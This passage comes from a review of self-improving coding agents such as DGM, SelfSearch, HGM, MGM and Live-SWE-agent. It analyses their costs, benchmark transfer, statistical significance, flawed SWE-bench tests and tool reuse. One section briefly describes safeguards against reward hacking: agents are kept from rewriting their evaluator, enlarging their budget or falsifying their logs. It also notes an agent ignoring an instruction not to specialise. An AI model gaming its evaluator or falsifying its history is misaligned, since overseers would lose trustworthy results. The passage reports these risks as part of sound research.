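The sessions were short. Each allowed up to 513 model calls, but the GPT search averaged only about 13 per session (281 calls over 22 sessions, including the two preliminary ones), and the DeepSeek search averaged about 38 (832 calls in total). The GPT search cost $6.52 and the DeepSeek search cost $4.03. SelfSearch avoids most of the expense of a system like the DGM because it never runs a benchmark during the search.

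Yang and colleagues reason that editing an agent takes much the same skills as other programming: reading unfamiliar code, finding out why something failed, making a change and checking it. The DGM is based on the assumption that better coding leads to better self-editing, and SelfSearch on the assumption that better self-editing leads to better coding.

SelfSearch always edits the latest agent in a lineage, which worked badly when Zhang and colleagues tried it with the DGM. Two differences may explain why it did not fail here. The SelfSearch models are much newer than the DGM's and probably break their own code less often. Each lineage can also read what the other did, so a good idea can survive even if one lineage misses it or implements it poorly.

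### From a clipped log to a search tool

An agent can build a helper in response to a difficulty, as happened with SelfSearch's text-search tool. In the GPT run, an agent in the capability lineage was studying the record of an earlier session when part of the output was cut off. In generation 6, it built a tool that searches files for a piece of text and limits how much it returns, so it could find the relevant passage without printing the whole record.

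In the same generation, the adaptive lineage built its reader for editing logs. In generation 7 the adaptive agent used that reader to open the capability lineage's record, and copied the search tool it found there along with its tests. The capability agent copied the reader in turn. It then ran into a new problem, because the reader limited the length of each excerpt but not the number of excerpts. For example, 40 excerpts of 2,000 characters would make a response of 80,000 characters. In generation 8 the capability agent added a limit on the whole response and a marker that lets the reader continue where it stopped.

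The DeepSeek run developed its search tool separately and mistakenly reused a method that suited shell output but not search results. In generation 2, the adaptive lineage had started to shorten long shell output by showing only the beginning and the end, which makes sense because error messages often come last. The lineage applied the same idea to file views in generation 4 and to search results in generation 5, where it could hide the text the agent was looking for. For example, if a match is in the middle of a 10,000-character line and the tool shows only the first and last 100 characters, it reports the match without displaying it.

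In generation 6, the capability agent read the record of this change and edited its own copy of the tool to centre each excerpt on the match. In generation 7, the adaptive agent reproduced the failure, then adopted the fix and checked that the match stayed visible. Neither a benchmark score nor a human comment revealed the fault.

This is good evidence that records of earlier edits can lead agents to real problems, but weaker evidence that the clipped log caused the GPT agent to build a search tool. Yang and colleagues had told the agents to base each change on a limitation in the records, so an agent was likely to cite one whatever it built. Text search is also an obvious tool for a coding agent, and the DeepSeek agents wrote one in their first generation, so the clipped log may have affected only when the GPT agent built its own. The repair of the hidden match doesn't have this problem.

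### What people still decide

The individual helpers did arise without hand design, since no one specified the performance tracker or told SelfSearch to build a log reader. But people made many of the decisions that shaped these helpers, and the agents could not change most of those decisions.

| Decision | DGM | DGM-H | SelfSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o1 for the diagnosis | Claude 4.5 Sonnet outside coding | GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4 Pro |
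| Starting tools | Shell and whole-file editor | Shell and editor with line ranges and text replacement | Shell, whole-file editor and a library of instructions |
| Evidence for the next change | Failed task, private tests and test results | Earlier agents and their results | Two records of earlier edits |
| Choice of parent | Formula with a fixed midpoint | Formula with a moving midpoint | Latest agent in the lineage |
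| Evaluation during the search | Coding benchmark | Tasks in each domain | Local checks only |
| Budget | 80 new agents | 100 iterations in the main runs | Ten generations in two lineages |
| Open to editing | The coding agent, but not the diagnosis | The task agent and the meta agent | The whole agent repository, but not the loop that runs it |

Some of these limits are deliberate safeguards. The DGM-H could easily raise its scores if it could rewrite its evaluator, so Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator and the task data outside the code that agents can edit. They also fix the parent-selection rule in the main experiments, which makes it easier to attribute differences between runs to the agents. In SelfSearch, the fixed loop controls the model's settings and keeps the logs, so an agent cannot give itself a larger budget or falsify its history.

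The instructions are a subtler form of human influence. The DGM and SelfSearch prompts include requests for reusable tools, and SelfSearch's capability prompt also includes an instruction to prefer a working mechanism when more instructions alone wouldn't supply the missing operation.

Yang and colleagues also developed their prompts over several pilot searches, revising the goals and guidance after inspecting the agents' logs and code changes. They did not test the pilot agents on benchmarks, which avoided fitting the prompts to the benchmarks, but they still changed the wording in response to what the agents built. For instance, the guidance for the DeepSeek agents discourages elaborate planning and bookkeeping unless observed behaviour justifies them, which suggests that earlier agents had done too much of both.

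The agents don't always follow such instructions. The capability prompt includes an instruction not to specialise in self-improvement sessions, but the GPT capability agent spent its last generations on the log reader. It seems to have followed the run's overall goal of getting better at improving agents.

### How much can a few sentences change?

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) measures the influence of instructions by changing only short statements of values and keeping everything else the same. The agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, repeatedly improved a program for solving a task, along with the tools around that program. Unlike the agents discussed so far, it did not edit its own harness, so the study bears only indirectly on the DGM and SelfSearch.

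The statements came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which psychologists use to describe what people care about. The theory treats openness to change as the opposite of conservation, and self-enhancement as the opposite of self-transcendence. The openness statement, for example, included an instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe, small adjustment. Liang and colleagues compared the four statements with two controls, a placebo passage of similar length about something unrelated and a one-sentence statement that the agent had no values.

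The six tasks were a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, packing circles into a square, matching product records, playing the number game 2048, symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits data) and a variant of Tetris. Liang and colleagues made ten runs for each combination of task and value statement. Each run had fifteen iterations of up to 30 minutes. The agent began each iteration with the code and notes it had last saved, but no memory of the earlier conversation. The system restored the original value statement each time so that the agent could not gradually rewrite it. After the run, a separate program scored the results on held-out data.

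Openness raised scores and conservation lowered them. Liang and colleagues measure the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run with a given set of values beats a run with no values, minus the chance of the reverse. Over all six tasks, delta was +0.38 for openness and −0.27 for conservation. Ignoring ties, an openness run would beat a run with no values about 69% of the time, and a conservation run would do so about 37% of the time. Self-transcendence lowered scores slightly (−0.16), while self-enhancement and the placebo made no clear difference. On the polygon problem, every openness run beat every conservation run.

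The effects varied between tasks. Openness made no clear difference in 2048, where self-transcendence did very badly. The placebo also lowered scores in 2048 (p = 0.037), but a meaningless passage probably doesn't make an agent worse at one game in particular. With 30 comparisons of final scores across the six tasks, one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance. The combined results are therefore more reliable than the result for any one task.

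The values also changed the algorithms, size and complexity of the solvers the agents wrote, even for the same task. Across tasks, held-out scores tracked the solver's size and complexity more closely than the run's cost, its length or the number of times the agent tested its work. One plausible explanation is that openness led agents to replace a weak algorithm, while conservation led them to keep tuning it. However, Liang and colleagues did not vary solver size separately, so it is unclear whether the more complex solvers caused the better scores.

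When the agents could revise their own values, the differences shrank as the best-performing values got worse and the worst-performing ones got better. Values that Liang and colleagues distilled from the AI literature gave no detectable benefit over having no values.

If a few sentences can affect both the code and the score this much, even the DGM-H's one-line instruction may not be neutral. It allows changes to any part of the codebase, which is closer to openness than to conservation. A DGM-H that started with an instruction to make small, safe changes might have built different helpers, or fewer of them.

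## Do the improvements carry over to other coding tasks, languages and models?

Self-improved agents usually score higher on coding tasks that were not used to improve them, but the gains range from almost nothing to 40 percentage points. The scores measure whole agents, so they cannot show which tool, if any, caused the gain.

### More work of the same kind

SICA's results come from the closest setting of all, because the benchmarks that measured its progress were also used to choose which agent made the next edit. Success on its 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% for the starting agent to 51% at iteration 15, after peaking at 53% one iteration earlier. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble competitive programming, success rose only from 65% to 71% and fell as low as 54% in between. The SWE-bench gain is nearly four times its standard error, while the LiveCodeBench gain is well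 under one standard error. LiveCodeBench problems depend more on theoretical reasoning, so better tools for finding and editing files probably help less.

SICA failed to improve at mathematics and science questions, even though it started below what o3-mini, the model it relied on, can score alone. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini scores 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science, an average of 83%, while the whole agent started at 76%. A harness that only forwarded each question to o3-mini at that setting would probably have beaten it. Robeyns and colleagues conclude that a harness can add little when the model already does well alone.

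The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a relative of the DGM that chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) used it to evolve an agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, then ran that agent with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the original SWE-bench. The agent matched the best officially checked result of any human-designed agent, which the paper calls "human-level" performance. An HGM agent also beat SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite when both used GPT-5 mini and the same budget.

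SWE-bench Lite draws on the same group of Python projects as SWE-bench Verified, so the tasks were new but not very different. Both comparisons are with other people's agents. They are good evidence that HGM produced a strong agent, but we would need the starting agent's score under the same conditions to measure how much of the improvement carried over.

### Other benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each of their two DGM runs and tested it on the other run's benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. It therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain from evolving on Polyglot, although its search had never used that benchmark. This is one of the strongest transfer results in the field because the two benchmarks and their runs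 differ so much.

Improvements carried over much less well in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench itself. If these percentages come from the DGM's 200-task sample, the gain over the starting agent is nine tasks, or about one standard error. The gain was probably small because most Polyglot tasks involve a single file, so an agent can improve on them without getting much better at navigating a large project.

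Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, found a similar pattern with newer models. Their system, MGM, extends HGM by sometimes showing an agent two logs to compare before it edits itself. The logs may come from the same agent on two tasks, or from agents of two lineages on the same task. The comparison should make it easier to tell a general weakness from a chance failure on one task. They ran HGM and MGM on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, then froze the resulting agents and tested them on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger codebases.

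| Agent | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Evolved by HGM | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Evolved by MGM | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

HGM's gain of 27 points on Polyglot almost disappeared on other benchmarks, while MGM's agent kept between a quarter and a third of its gain. However, the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per benchmark. If so, HGM's fall on SWE-bench Pro amounts to two tasks, and MGM's two gains together are about twice their standard error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, so a luckier HGM run might have transferred better.

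The best test of transfer between programming languages alone is a version of the DGM that Zhang and colleagues restricted to Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all the languages, and somewhat worse on the other languages. In those other languages, it still clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider, an open-source coding assistant whose developer maintains Polyglot. The agent therefore became slightly specialised in Python, but most of the improvements also helped in other languages.

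### Other models

Zhang and colleagues also kept the DGM's best agents as they were and changed the model that ran them.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
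| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

They conclude that the improvements generalise across models on both benchmarks. Only the SWE-bench results support this. The two Claude gains on Polyglot are about three tasks each out of 225, far too few to distinguish from luck. Perhaps the Polyglot search mostly fixed difficulties that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

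Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the newest of the three models, so it is odd that its starting score on SWE-bench, 19.0%, is the lowest. In the evolved harness, it scores highest by a wide margin. The bare harness seems to have hidden the difference between the models.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with agents that they had evolved on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved by HGM | Evolved by MGM |
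|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The evolved agents gained more with the DeepSeek models than with the model used in the search. The gains with V4 Pro are around three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the starting scores are suspiciously low. In the SelfSearch experiments, a different starting agent solved 81.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks with V4 Flash. Those tasks included the DGM's 60-task subset, which Liu and colleagues also used.

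Differences in model version and running limits may explain part of this 30-point gap. The rest suggests that the DeepSeek models had a specific problem with the starting harness in the MGM experiments, such as a tool format they often got wrong. An evolved harness that happened to avoid the problem would score much higher. That would help anyone using those models, but the higher score would exaggerate how much the harness had improved in general.

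### SelfSearch on three benchmarks

SelfSearch uses no benchmark tasks during its search, so every benchmark is new to its agents. The agents also do the tasks with different models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which are cheaper relatives of the editing models. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task in US cents for the starting and final agents of each lineage.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Capability agent | Adaptive agent |
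|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | GPT | 75.0%, 0.96¢ | 77.5%, 0.91¢ | 75.0%, 0.93¢ |
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | DeepSeek | 81.7%, 2.14¢ | 86.7%, 1.69¢ | 86.7%, 1.84¢ |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | GPT | 53.3%, 1.31¢ | 60.0%, 1.35¢ | 58.3%, 1.33¢ |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | DeepSeek | 68.3%, 5.21¢ | 66.7%, 3.21¢ | 73.3%, 3.32¢ |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GPT | 43.8%, 2.12¢ | 55.1%, 2.19¢ | 44.9%, 1.99¢ |
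| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | DeepSeek | 65.2%, 3.01¢ | 73.0%, 2.64¢ | 71.9%, 2.50¢ |

In all six rows, the average of the two final agents is higher than the starting score. Taken separately, the agents improved in ten of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and got worse in one. DeepSeek's capability agent got worse on SWE-bench Multilingual, where it fell from 41 tasks solved (68.3%) to 40 (66.7%), but the average cost also fell by 38%. On the 37 tasks that both the starting agent and the evolved agent solved, the evolved agent cost less than half as much.

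Almost all the savings came with DeepSeek, where costs fell by 12% to 38%. GPT's costs rose or fell by about 6% at most. DeepSeek had more room for savings because its starting agent averaged 44 model calls per SWE-bench Verified task, compared with 14 for GPT's.

Yang and colleagues also tested each model family on SWE-bench Verified with agents that the other family had edited. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 83.3% and 85.0% of tasks with the two agents that GPT had edited, up from 81.7% with the starting agent. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 79.2% and 76.7% with the agents that DeepSeek had edited, up from 75.0%. Each gain amounts to between two and five tasks. Luna did slightly better with DeepSeek's agents than with GPT's, so these results show no sign that an agent suits only the model family that edited it.

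SelfSearch also performed comparably to two searches guided by scores. Each of these made ten revisions, tested every revision on ten SWE-bench tasks and kept the one with the highest score. Linear search always edited the latest agent, while archive search could also edit earlier ones. The table gives success on the other 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks, success on SWE-bench Multilingual, and the cost of the search. Where SelfSearch has two scores, the first is the capability agent's.

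| Search | Model | Verified | Multilingual | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT | 77.3% | 60.0% | $12.35 |
| Archive | GPT | 76.4% | 56.7% | $7.53 |
| SelfSearch | GPT | 78.2%, 75.5% | 60.0%, 58.3% | $6.52 |
| Linear | DeepSeek | 81.8% | 73.3% | $8.59 |
| Archive | DeepSeek | 86.4% | 70.0% | $7.90 |
| SelfSearch | DeepSeek | 87.3%, 87.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% | $4.03 |

The score-guided searches were weak baselines, though. They scored each revision on ten tasks, which gives a standard error of about 13 points at these success rates, so choosing the best of ten revisions was largely a matter of luck. The DGM tests its promising agents on 60 to 200 tasks, which costs far more. SelfSearch matched score-guided search with ten-task scores, but it is unclear whether it would match one that tested revisions on more tasks.

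### How much can 120 tasks show?

The DeepSeek agents' rise from 81.7% to 86.7% on SWE-bench Verified is a rise from 98 to 104 solved tasks. If the starting agent and the evolved agent had each faced a separate random sample of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.817 × 0.183 / 120 + 0.867 × 0.133 / 120) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The gain of 5.0 points is about one standard error, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much nearly 30% of the time. Even on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

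But both agents attempted the same 120 tasks, so a paired comparison is more precise. Only tasks that one agent solved and the other failed help show which is better. Yang and colleagues report that both agents solved 95 tasks, so the evolved agent solved nine that the other failed, and failed three that the other solved. Pairing the results lowers the standard error to about 2.9 points. If the agents were equally good, each of these 12 tasks would be equally likely to favor either agent, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. The result is still inconclusive, but it is stronger evidence than it appeared to be in the unpaired calculation.

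The same subtraction works on the other benchmarks. Adding up all 269 tasks gives these totals:

| Final agent | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Chance of so uneven a split if the agents were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, capability | 28 | 11 | 1% |
| GPT, adaptive | 18 | 14 | 60% |
| DeepSeek, capability | 25 | 13 | 7% |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 26 | 11 | 2% |

At least two of the four agents are therefore probably better than the starting agent, but GPT's adaptive agent may be no better. Both agents in a family are compared with the same run of the starting agent, so if that run scored low by chance, both look better than they are.

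These percentages also apply only to these particular agents. Yang and colleagues ran the full search once per model family, and testing the same agents on more tasks would not show how often a new search produces a good one. The DGM's three Polyglot runs, which all did well, are better evidence of how often a search succeeds.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that casts doubt on the human filtering behind SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

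The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. If they are equally common in SelfSearch's sample, about 20 of the 120 tasks have faulty tests and 100 don't. DeepSeek's evolved agents solved 104, so they would have had to pass some of the faulty tests too. A solution can still pass an overly narrow test if it happens to match the details the test checks, which is more likely when the model has memorized the published fix. At scores this high, a gain of a few points may have little to do with better programming.

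Faulty tests and memorized answers matter less for comparing two harnesses than for judging a single score, because both agents face the same tests and use a model that has memorized the same answers. Tasks that no agent can pass still make a real improvement look smaller. The comparison can also mislead if the new harness makes it easier for the model to recall a known fix, for instance by showing it the relevant lines more often.

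Without SWE-bench Verified, the four SelfSearch agents gained 21, 12, 16 and 17 tasks and lost 7, 8, 10 and 8, in the order of the table above. All four still gained more than they lost, so the improvement does not depend on the benchmark with the known faults. The models' training data may include the other benchmarks too, but Zhang and colleagues consider this less likely for Polyglot, which is more obscure.

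### Were the starting agents too easy to beat?

Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM's first agent as "intentionally lightweight", so that any improvement would be clear. A large gain may therefore only mean that the agent acquired what every serious coding agent already has. SelfSearch and SICA also started with whole-file editing, although SICA had more components, including sub-agents and an overseer that watched for loops.

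The evolved agents compare well with agents that people built. The DGM's best agent was about level with the best checked open-source agent on SWE-bench Verified and far ahead of Aider on Polyglot. The Aider comparison somewhat favors the DGM, since the leaderboard run by Aider's developer allows a second try after seeing test results, while the DGM experiments allowed only one try. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents were still ahead on SWE-bench.

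SelfSearch has a more recent comparison, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The Apache Maka project had tested nine public harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Codex came first, solving 73 of 89 tasks. Yang and colleagues used the same model and matching settings to run DeepSeek's capability agent, which a search costing $4.03 had produced, and it also solved 73. Both agents solved 66 of the same tasks, and each solved seven that the other did not.

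The tie is good evidence against the worry that SelfSearch's agents look good only when compared with a weak starting agent. It doesn't show how much of the 82.0% came from self-improvement, because there is no score for the starting agent at those settings, which allowed more reasoning and longer runs. With a model this capable, even an agent with two simple tools might reach most of that score.

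There is also some evidence that agents keep improving when they start with better tools. The DGM-H started with a better editor than the DGM and still gained about as much on Polyglot. A stronger test would be to start the search from a harness like Codex and see whether it finds further improvements. If it did not, self-improvement would still be a cheap way to build a good harness, but we would have less reason to expect it to produce better harnesses than human engineers have built.

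### Does the harness matter less for a stronger model?

These gains might shrink as models improve, because stronger models may need less help. SICA's results on mathematics and science fit this idea. So do the results of the DGM's Polyglot agent, which helped o3-mini a great deal but barely helped the higher-scoring Claude models.

Other results show the opposite. On SWE-bench Verified, the DGM's agent helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the MGM experiments from August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, although a clash with the starting harness may have inflated its gains. In SelfSearch, DeepSeek started ahead of GPT on all three benchmarks and its agents still improved more on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT had the largest single gain on Terminal-Bench.

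Whether improvements carry over seems to depend mostly on how much the starting harness limits a model on a particular kind of task. A strong model has little use for better tools on a task it can answer in one step, but it may gain a lot from them on a long repair job in a large codebase, where it has to find the right files before it can fix anything. Better models will probably make some current helpers unnecessary, but people will also give those models longer jobs, where a poor harness can cause problems at more points.

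## Are the tools themselves used again on later tasks?

Counting the calls in an agent's logs shows which tools it used. A higher score does not show that the agent used the tools it had stored, because a new instruction, a habit of retrying after a failure or clearer error messages could also have raised the score.

### What the SelfSearch agents called

Yang and colleagues counted how many of the 269 tasks in their three benchmarks led the final SelfSearch agents to call each tool at least once. Averaged over the two lineages, the GPT agents used their text-search tool on 8.6% of tasks and the DeepSeek agents used theirs on 23.6%. The GPT agents used their line-range viewing tool on 40.3% of tasks and the DeepSeek agents used theirs on 33.8%. The table gives the percentages for each agent and tool.

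| Tool | Agent | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-text replacement | GPT, capability | 98.3 | 98.3 | 32.6 | 76.6 |
| | GPT, adaptive | 100.0 | 98.3 | 38.2 | 79.2 |
| | DeepSeek, capability | 96.7 | 95.0 | 24.7 | 72.5 |
| | DeepSeek, adaptive | 97.5 | 93.3 | 20.2 | 71.0 |
| Line-range viewing | GPT, capability | 48.3 | 45.0 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
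| | GPT, adaptive | 55.8 | 53.3 | 15.7 | 42.0 |
| | DeepSeek, capability | 43.3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| | DeepSeek, adaptive | 54.2 | 55.0 | 6.7 | 38.7 |
| Text search | GPT, capability | 9.2 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| | GPT, adaptive | 13.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| | DeepSeek, capability | 34.2 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| | DeepSeek, adaptive | 40.8 | 31.7 | 1.1 | 25.7 |

The GPT agents also had two tools that they hardly used. One agent used character-range viewing on a single task, and neither ever called the editing-log reader, which had taken up most of the second half of their search. This is unsurprising, since ordinary programming tasks don't come with editing logs.

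The agents may have searched text more often than the low figures suggest, because the count leaves out searches run through the shell with `grep`, the standard search command. The agents used all three tools much less on Terminal-Bench, probably because its tasks depend more on running commands than on repairing existing files.

In one logged task, the GPT capability agent repaired a function in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. It then used its text-search tool to find the related tests and the code that called the function, read that code, and ran the tests. The agent's predecessor had built the tool for self-improvement, to get through a truncated editing record, and the agent reused it here to check a repair in someone else's project.

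### Use without benefit, and benefit without use

The basic file tools do get reused, but it is harder to tell whether they help. GPT's adaptive agent used exact-text replacement on all 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 90 of them, the same number as the starting agent, whose file editor could only replace whole files. On the 84 tasks that both agents solved, the adaptive agent cost 13.6% less. Exact-text replacement may have contributed to that saving, but the agent also had other new tools and instructions that could explain it.

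On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, DeepSeek's capability agent solved 13 tasks that the starting agent had failed, and failed six that the starting agent had solved. At least seven of the 13 new successes involved neither text search nor line-range viewing, because the agent never called text search on this benchmark and used line-range viewing on only six tasks. Exact-text replacement may have helped, since the agent used it on 22 tasks, and some of the successes may be luck.

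Another candidate is the DeepSeek agents' improved reporting of shell output, which could affect almost any command. It added no new tool, so it doesn't appear in the count of tool calls. Such a count can therefore leave out the most useful changes.

The direct test would be to remove one tool and run the agent again. Yang and colleagues ran versions of the search without editing records, or with the starting agent doing all the editing, but they never removed an individual tool from a finished agent.

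### Libraries with almost no reuse

Studies of mathematical systems give more reason for caution. In library learning, a system writes functions or lemmas (small proved statements) as it works, stores them and retrieves them for later problems. LEGO-Prover does this for formal proofs. Its prover turns an informal proof into one that the proof checker Isabelle can verify, while its evolver writes and revises lemmas for the library. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) reports that the growing library raises the system's success on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems.

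In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for lemmas that appeared in more than one solution. LEGO-Prover had written over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the prover in its successful final attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A more lenient search, which matched only the lemmas' names, found six that appeared twice.

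They also gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. Over two runs on 12 problems, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test was very small, but the result is consistent with the logs.

A second system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems. It generates 15 programs for each problem and takes a majority vote on the answer. Five programs ignore the library of stored functions, five create a new function and five use a stored one. In 3,201 test questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found three correct solutions that reused a learned function. In two of them, the function checked whether a number was prime, and in the third, whether a number was a perfect square.

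When researchers replaced TroVE's five library attempts with more attempts of the other two kinds, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. They concluded that TroVE's gains came mainly from voting over many attempts, and LEGO-Prover's from retrying lemmas that had failed.

A lemma could still be useful as a template to adapt, even if nobody copies it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. For each lemma, they calculated the smallest share of its words and symbols that would have to be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear in a given proof. Extra text in the proof did not increase this share. If a lemma has 40 words and symbols and 10 need changing, the share is 25%.

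Researchers compared the lemmas that LEGO-Prover had given to the prover with others that it had written but not given. The lemmas it had given were more likely to closely match at least one proof, so the prover did use them. But they were no more likely than the others to match two proofs. Most seem to have been useful for at most one problem.

LEGO-Prover still appeared to beat Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library, when each had 50 attempts per problem. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, it solved 29.3%, compared with 23.1% for the simpler method. However, each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, mostly because the evolver was also running. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cut its attempts to match the simpler method's budget, it solved 23.8%, about the same as the simpler method. With o3-mini on a tenth of the problems, the same adjustment lowered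 its score from 27.8% to 15.3%, below the simpler method's 19.4%.

### Does this apply to coding agents?

The SelfSearch counts show that general file tools don't have the very low reuse rates found for lemmas. A lemma about one inequality has few other uses, whereas almost every repair involves reading and editing files. SelfSearch's agents also choose from only a handful of tools, while LEGO-Prover has to retrieve the right lemma from thousands. For some problems, LEGO-Prover retrieved only lemmas that it retrieved for no other problem, so those lemmas could not be reused across problems.

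The finding probably does apply to narrower helpers. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied to need shared functions, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they had in common. Similarly, coding agents already have `grep` for text search, which may be why the GPT agents seldom called their own version.

Outside mathematics, there is also some evidence from DynaSaur, a general-purpose agent that writes and stores Python functions as it works. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that its developers reported excellent scores on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but little direct reuse of the stored functions.

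The cost objection applies fully to coding agents, but it doesn't explain SelfSearch's gains, because the evolved agents cost about the same per task as the starting agent, or less. It is a bigger concern for the DGM, because some of its agents make several attempts at each task. A fair comparison would let the starting agent make several attempts too.

### Making new tools for every task

The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips the library and writes whatever tools it needs for the task at hand. It builds on mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell, and changes two pieces of text. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool as a Python script and run it. After each command, the model receives a short prompt to reflect on its work so far and consider whether a new tool would help.

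The instructions tell the model that its tools need not be general, whereas the DGM and SelfSearch prompts ask for general tools. Some of the tools it wrote are very specific. While working on Open Library, a book-cataloguing project, the agent wrote a script that displays MARC files, a format for library records. Others are of a familiar kind, such as a search tool that skips irrelevant folders, shows the code around each match and stops after 20 matches. An editing tool prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace, whereas the usual shell command, `sed`, reports success even when it changes nothing.

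The table gives success and average cost per task on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8%, 4¢ | 63.0%, 5¢ |
| GPT-5 | 65.0%, 28¢ | 68.4%, 27¢ |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6%, 56¢ | 75.4%, 68¢ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2%, 46¢ | 77.4%, 48¢ |

The gains of three to five points are each one to two standard errors, if we treat the runs as independent. Since all four models improved, the effect is probably real. With Claude, the agent also solved 45.8% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code. That gap could easily be chance, but matching SWE-agent from such a simple start is still impressive.

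It is less clear that the tools caused the improvement. Xia and colleagues tried three versions on 50 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet:

| Version | Success | Tools written per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool-making | 62% | 0 |
| Instructions only | 64% | 2.92 |
| Instructions and reflection message | 76% | 3.28 |

The version with instructions alone wrote nearly as many tools as the full version, but solved only one more task than the agent that wrote none. Most of the gain came with the reflection message. Xia and colleagues think the message reminds the model to design tools suited to the particular issue. But stopping to review its work after every command might help the model even if it wrote no tools. Testing a reflection message that doesn't mention tools would help separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, and its 14-point gain is about three times the gain on the full benchmark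 with the same model.

Making tools can hurt a weak model. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 44% to 14% when it made tools. It failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. An agent that already has a working tool stored at least avoids the difficulty of writing one.

Live-SWE-agent may call a script it has written many times during one task, but it starts the next task with only the shell, so its results don't measure reuse across tasks. Xia and colleagues leave saving the useful tools for future work. Many of the tools seem worth saving, since those from different tasks form recognisable groups for editing, viewing and searching. Some of this repetition comes from the prompt, which tells the model to create at least a simple editing tool for every task.

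### When is it worth storing a tool?

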